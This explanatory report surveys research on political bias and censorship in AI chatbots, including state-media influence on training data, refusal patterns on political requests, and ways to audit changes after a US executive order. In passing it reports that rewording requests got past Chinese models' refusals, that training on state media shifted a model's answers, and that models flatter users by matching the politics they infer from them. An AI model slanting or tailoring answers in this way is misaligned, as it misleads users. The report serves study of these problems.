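The American models mostly didn't favour repressive governments in the opinions they gave, and all ten models taken together were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave on China favoured the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84 per cent of its opinions on China and 2 per cent of its opinions on Turkey.

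The Board says it can't determine the cause. The test also covered only ten places, so its estimate that a repressive legal system multiplies the odds of refusal by about 8.6 has a wide plausible range, from 2.75 to 27. Consumer chatbots have their own system prompts and filters, so their users may get different results.

The most relevant result for the United States is that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made the anti-Trump flyer every time, eight months after Trump's order on "woke AI". The four American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused none of the requests about foreign democracies, including some set in Washington, Chicago and Boston. The order concerned diversity policy, not criticism of the president, but if it had made companies afraid of offending him, that fear should have affected how their models handled the flyer.

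AEI's *Chilling political dissent* notes that all but one of the examples of distorted answers in the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on accuracy are hypothetical. The Board, by contrast, had thousands of real examples, and they concern foreign rulers.

### State media in the training data

The evidence that state media influence foreign companies' models comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a May 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues. It reports six linked studies, which begin with training data and end with commercial chatbots.

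Researchers searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, for five-word sequences that also appear in Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed them correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text, which suggests that their training data also included state media.

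The third study was an experiment in which researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This is the strongest causal evidence in any of these tests, because only the added text changed.

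Two further studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine human judges, who didn't know the original language of each answer, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that ChatGPT said China generally isn't considered a democracy when asked in English, but said the answer depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

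The last study covered 37 countries with one dominant language each and linked tight media control to friendlier answers in the local language. Where the press was free, answers in the local language and in English differed little. The link to media control is only a correlation. People in a country with a controlled press may also write more favourably about their government out of fear or agreement, and a model would learn that as well.

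According to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. One of them, Brandon Stewart, said that efforts to shape public discussion can "sometimes unintentionally" influence models that the state doesn't control (Princeton SPIA, 2026). But the result gives governments a reason to try to influence them deliberately, since propaganda on the open web may now reach people through chatbots who would never read a state newspaper.

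Solomon Messing, another co-author, reports on his site, solomonmg, that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese than older ones. He ranked nine current models by how favourably they described China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages.

Refusals and slant seem to follow different patterns. In Pan and Xu's data, refusals depended much more on where a model came from than on the language of the question. In Waight and colleagues' data, the language of the question changed the slant even in American models. A democracy could therefore keep its own government from influencing chatbots, and its citizens could still read a foreign government's views in the answers, particularly if they ask in that country's language.

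### Scores for countries and companies

These studies measure models' outputs, while The Future of Free Speech (2025) also scored the laws and policies behind them, comparing six jurisdictions on subjects such as defamation, hate speech, elections and copyright. It separately scored eight companies' models.

| Jurisdiction | Score for law | Models from there, with their scores |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% | Grok 4 (65.2%), GPT-5 (60.3%), Claude Sonnet 4 (58.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.4%), Llama 4 (57.9%) |
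| European Union | 91.3% | Mistral Medium 3.1 (45.8%) |
| Brazil | 85.8% | None tested |
| South Korea | 70.0% | None tested |
| India | 58.5% | None tested |
| China | 12.0% | DeepSeek-V3.1 (31.5%), Qwen3 (21.9%) |

Each model's score combines ratings of the company's usage policies, its openness about training, its support for users and the model's performance on 64 controversial but lawful prompts, so it isn't a refusal rate. Mistral's model was among the most open in the prompt tests but came sixth overall because of its scores on the other criteria. Grok 4 scored perfectly on the prompts but only 65.2 per cent overall. The gap between Grok's and Mistral's overall scores is therefore a poor guide to the differences a user would notice.

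The differences between countries depend on expert judgment about which laws matter, so the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU is too small to mean much. The gap between China and any of the democracies is large enough to remain under almost any method. Three months after Trump signed the "woke AI" order, the United States ranked first. That is reasonable for a score of the whole legal system, since the order binds only suppliers, but it also means the score would barely reflect influence through contracts.

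Models refused to write social media posts more often than abstract arguments on the same subject. The researchers thought companies might be more nervous about text that a user could publish. The Oversight Board similarly found more refusals for flyers than for poems.

### Did the 2025 order change American models?

No published study adequately answers this question. Tests of American models from before and after 23 July 2025 used different questions, models and scoring methods, so their results can't be directly compared.

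Earlier tests show that models were already changing. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds* describes a study in which researchers at Peking University and Renmin University gave successive versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on economic and social scales. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* says they ran the quiz more than 3,000 times and that the versions dated from June and November 2023. The newer versions were still on the liberal side but had moved to the right.

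Chatbots were also refusing fewer controversial prompts. In an article published by FIRE, the Future of Free Speech reported that they refused more than 40 per cent of its prompts in 2024 and about 25 per cent when it repeated the test in 2025. It published the second round in April, three months before the order.

Grok's answers shifted just before the order. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises tests by *The New York Times*, which found that by 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Musk had promised to make Grok less "woke", so his wishes explain the shift better than a contract term that didn't exist yet. A study that ran from early July to August would probably have attributed Musk's changes to the order.

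After the order, most models still leaned left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios and scored them from –100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's average was slightly conservative but not reliably different from zero.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a *Washington Post* test of six models in June 2026. Eighty per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases. These results make a large effect unlikely, at least outside Google. A small effect is still possible, because there is no matching test from 2025 and nobody knows how far left the same companies' models would otherwise have leaned by 2026.

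*Changing Tunes*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest in design. It follows answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models over time, using questions based on real changes in regulation. But all three companies sell to the American government, so the paper can't compare them with companies the order didn't cover.

A model's politics are hard to measure because its answers depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that leaned left by default. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. One reading is that the models match their answers to the questioner's likely views, and treat a researcher with a political questionnaire as a liberal. If so, a company could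 seem to have changed its model's politics when it had only changed how much the model tailors its answers to the user.

The question format is another problem. Manhattan Institute's *Measuring political preferences in AI systems* argues that political quizzes have their own biases and that forcing a model to choose from fixed answers doesn't resemble normal use. The Peking University study relied on such a quiz, and so did Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which examined how chatbots had changed with politics in Washington.

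### A test that could settle it

A better study would use dated versions of the models. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues recommend this in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* because companies often update commercial models without telling users. Researchers would give identical prompts to versions from before and after the order, starting with versions from before the November 2024 election in case companies changed their models as soon as Trump won.

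They would also need companies that sell nothing to the American government. Suppose 60 per cent of the suppliers' answers on disputed subjects gave only the progressive side before the order and 45 per cent did afterwards. That looks like a fall of 15 points. But if the figure for the other companies fell from 58 to 50 per cent, 8 of those points probably reflect something that affected everybody, such as customers' complaints. The estimated effect of the order is the difference between the two changes:

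*(45 – 60) – (50 – 58) = –7 points.*

The prompts should include subjects that the order names, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, and political subjects that it doesn't, such as taxes. If the suppliers' models changed only on the named subjects, the order would be a much more convincing explanation than a general move to the right. Some questions should have factual answers, so that researchers can tell whether a model became more balanced or less accurate. Researchers should ask open questions on many days, vary what the user reveals about their politics, and have judges from both parties score the answers without knowing their company or date.

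Three dates to check are July 2025, when Trump signed the order; December 2025, when the White House budget office issued its instructions; and October 2026, when the General Services Administration's softer contract clause took effect. Anthropic is an unusual test case because the Pentagon excluded it in March 2026, which removed part of its reason to please the government.

The study compares only eight companies, four suppliers and four others, which is a serious weakness. Eight companies can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if the real division produced the largest difference of all 70, that would happen by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. A slightly smaller difference would be hard to distinguish from luck. The comparison companies might also adjust their models to avoid attacks from officials or to win later contracts, which would make the study underestimate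 the effect.

Many past chatbot answers are already lost. The Carnegie Endowment wants daily or weekly monitoring because researchers can't go back and ask what a chatbot would have said last month. Anyone who kept the weights of a downloadable model can still run it, though, and companies keep some dated versions of closed models available for a time.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025). The paper about the project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), mostly pools the answers and leaves how they changed over time for later work. The answers are a large baseline for comparison with today's models. Someone could ask those models the less dated questions, although questions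 about Kamala Harris's campaign wouldn't mean the same thing now.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) argues for standard audits that detect political drift from a model's answers alone, so that they work without the company's cooperation. The audits would have to cover public chatbots as well as the versions for developers, since a change to a chatbot's system prompt may not appear in the developers' version. They still couldn't test a version that a company supplies only to an agency. If they found an effect, it would show that the purchasing condition worked, but not that AI competition was the reason for the condition.

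### Does alignment research help censors?

Ball and Hackemann conclude that research on *alignment*, which means making a system act on human intentions and values, also improves tools for censorship, because safety techniques work no matter who chooses the values. Methods that make a model refuse requests more reliably, for example, also help censors.

They think the danger is growing because more people get their information from AI and few companies supply it. They cite a Reuters survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year. They call a restriction misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. They don't include every disputed restriction because countries differ about where hate speech begins.

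Tests show that Chinese companies have trained models to recognise subjects the state cares about and to treat them differently from equivalent subjects in other countries. Censors blocked topics for years with keyword filters, without needing alignment research. But China also requires chatbots to give acceptable answers to many questions about its politics, which a filter can't do. Liu and colleagues found that rewording a request got past most of the Chinese models' refusals, while Claude and Gemini resisted rewording much better. If Chinese companies could match that reliability, their users would find the censorship harder to avoid.

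Ball and Hackemann note that someone who takes the danger more seriously than they do might want to stop alignment research altogether. Such a person could argue that adults can write a dangerous pamphlet in a word processor, and nobody expects Microsoft to check it. On this view, the tricks that get past a model's refusals are a safeguard for freedom, like the software that lets people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. Ball and Hackemann reject ending alignment research because the same tricks help criminals, and because a badly aligned system that acts by itself could do direct harm.

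Alignment methods could let a government control information less visibly than a ban would. Banning a model outright, as China does, is simpler, but it is public. Users may not suspect that a model is leaving out one side of an argument.

The strongest argument that democracies can resist this pressure is that they have constitutions and independent courts. Courts would almost certainly strike down an American law that ordered chatbots to support the president. But they can act only on government pressure that someone reveals. Owners can also change chatbots without government pressure, as Musk did with Grok, and Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment might protect an owner who manipulates a chatbot by choice.

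Their remedies are disclosure of training methods to independent auditors, better tests for political bias and suppressed information, public education and, above all, a variety of competing models. The Oversight Board's results show how variety helps. A protester in Brisbane who couldn't get a flyer against Xi Jinping from Claude Sonnet 4 could have got one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. Switching chatbots would help much less in China, because every public chatbot there has to pass the same political test.
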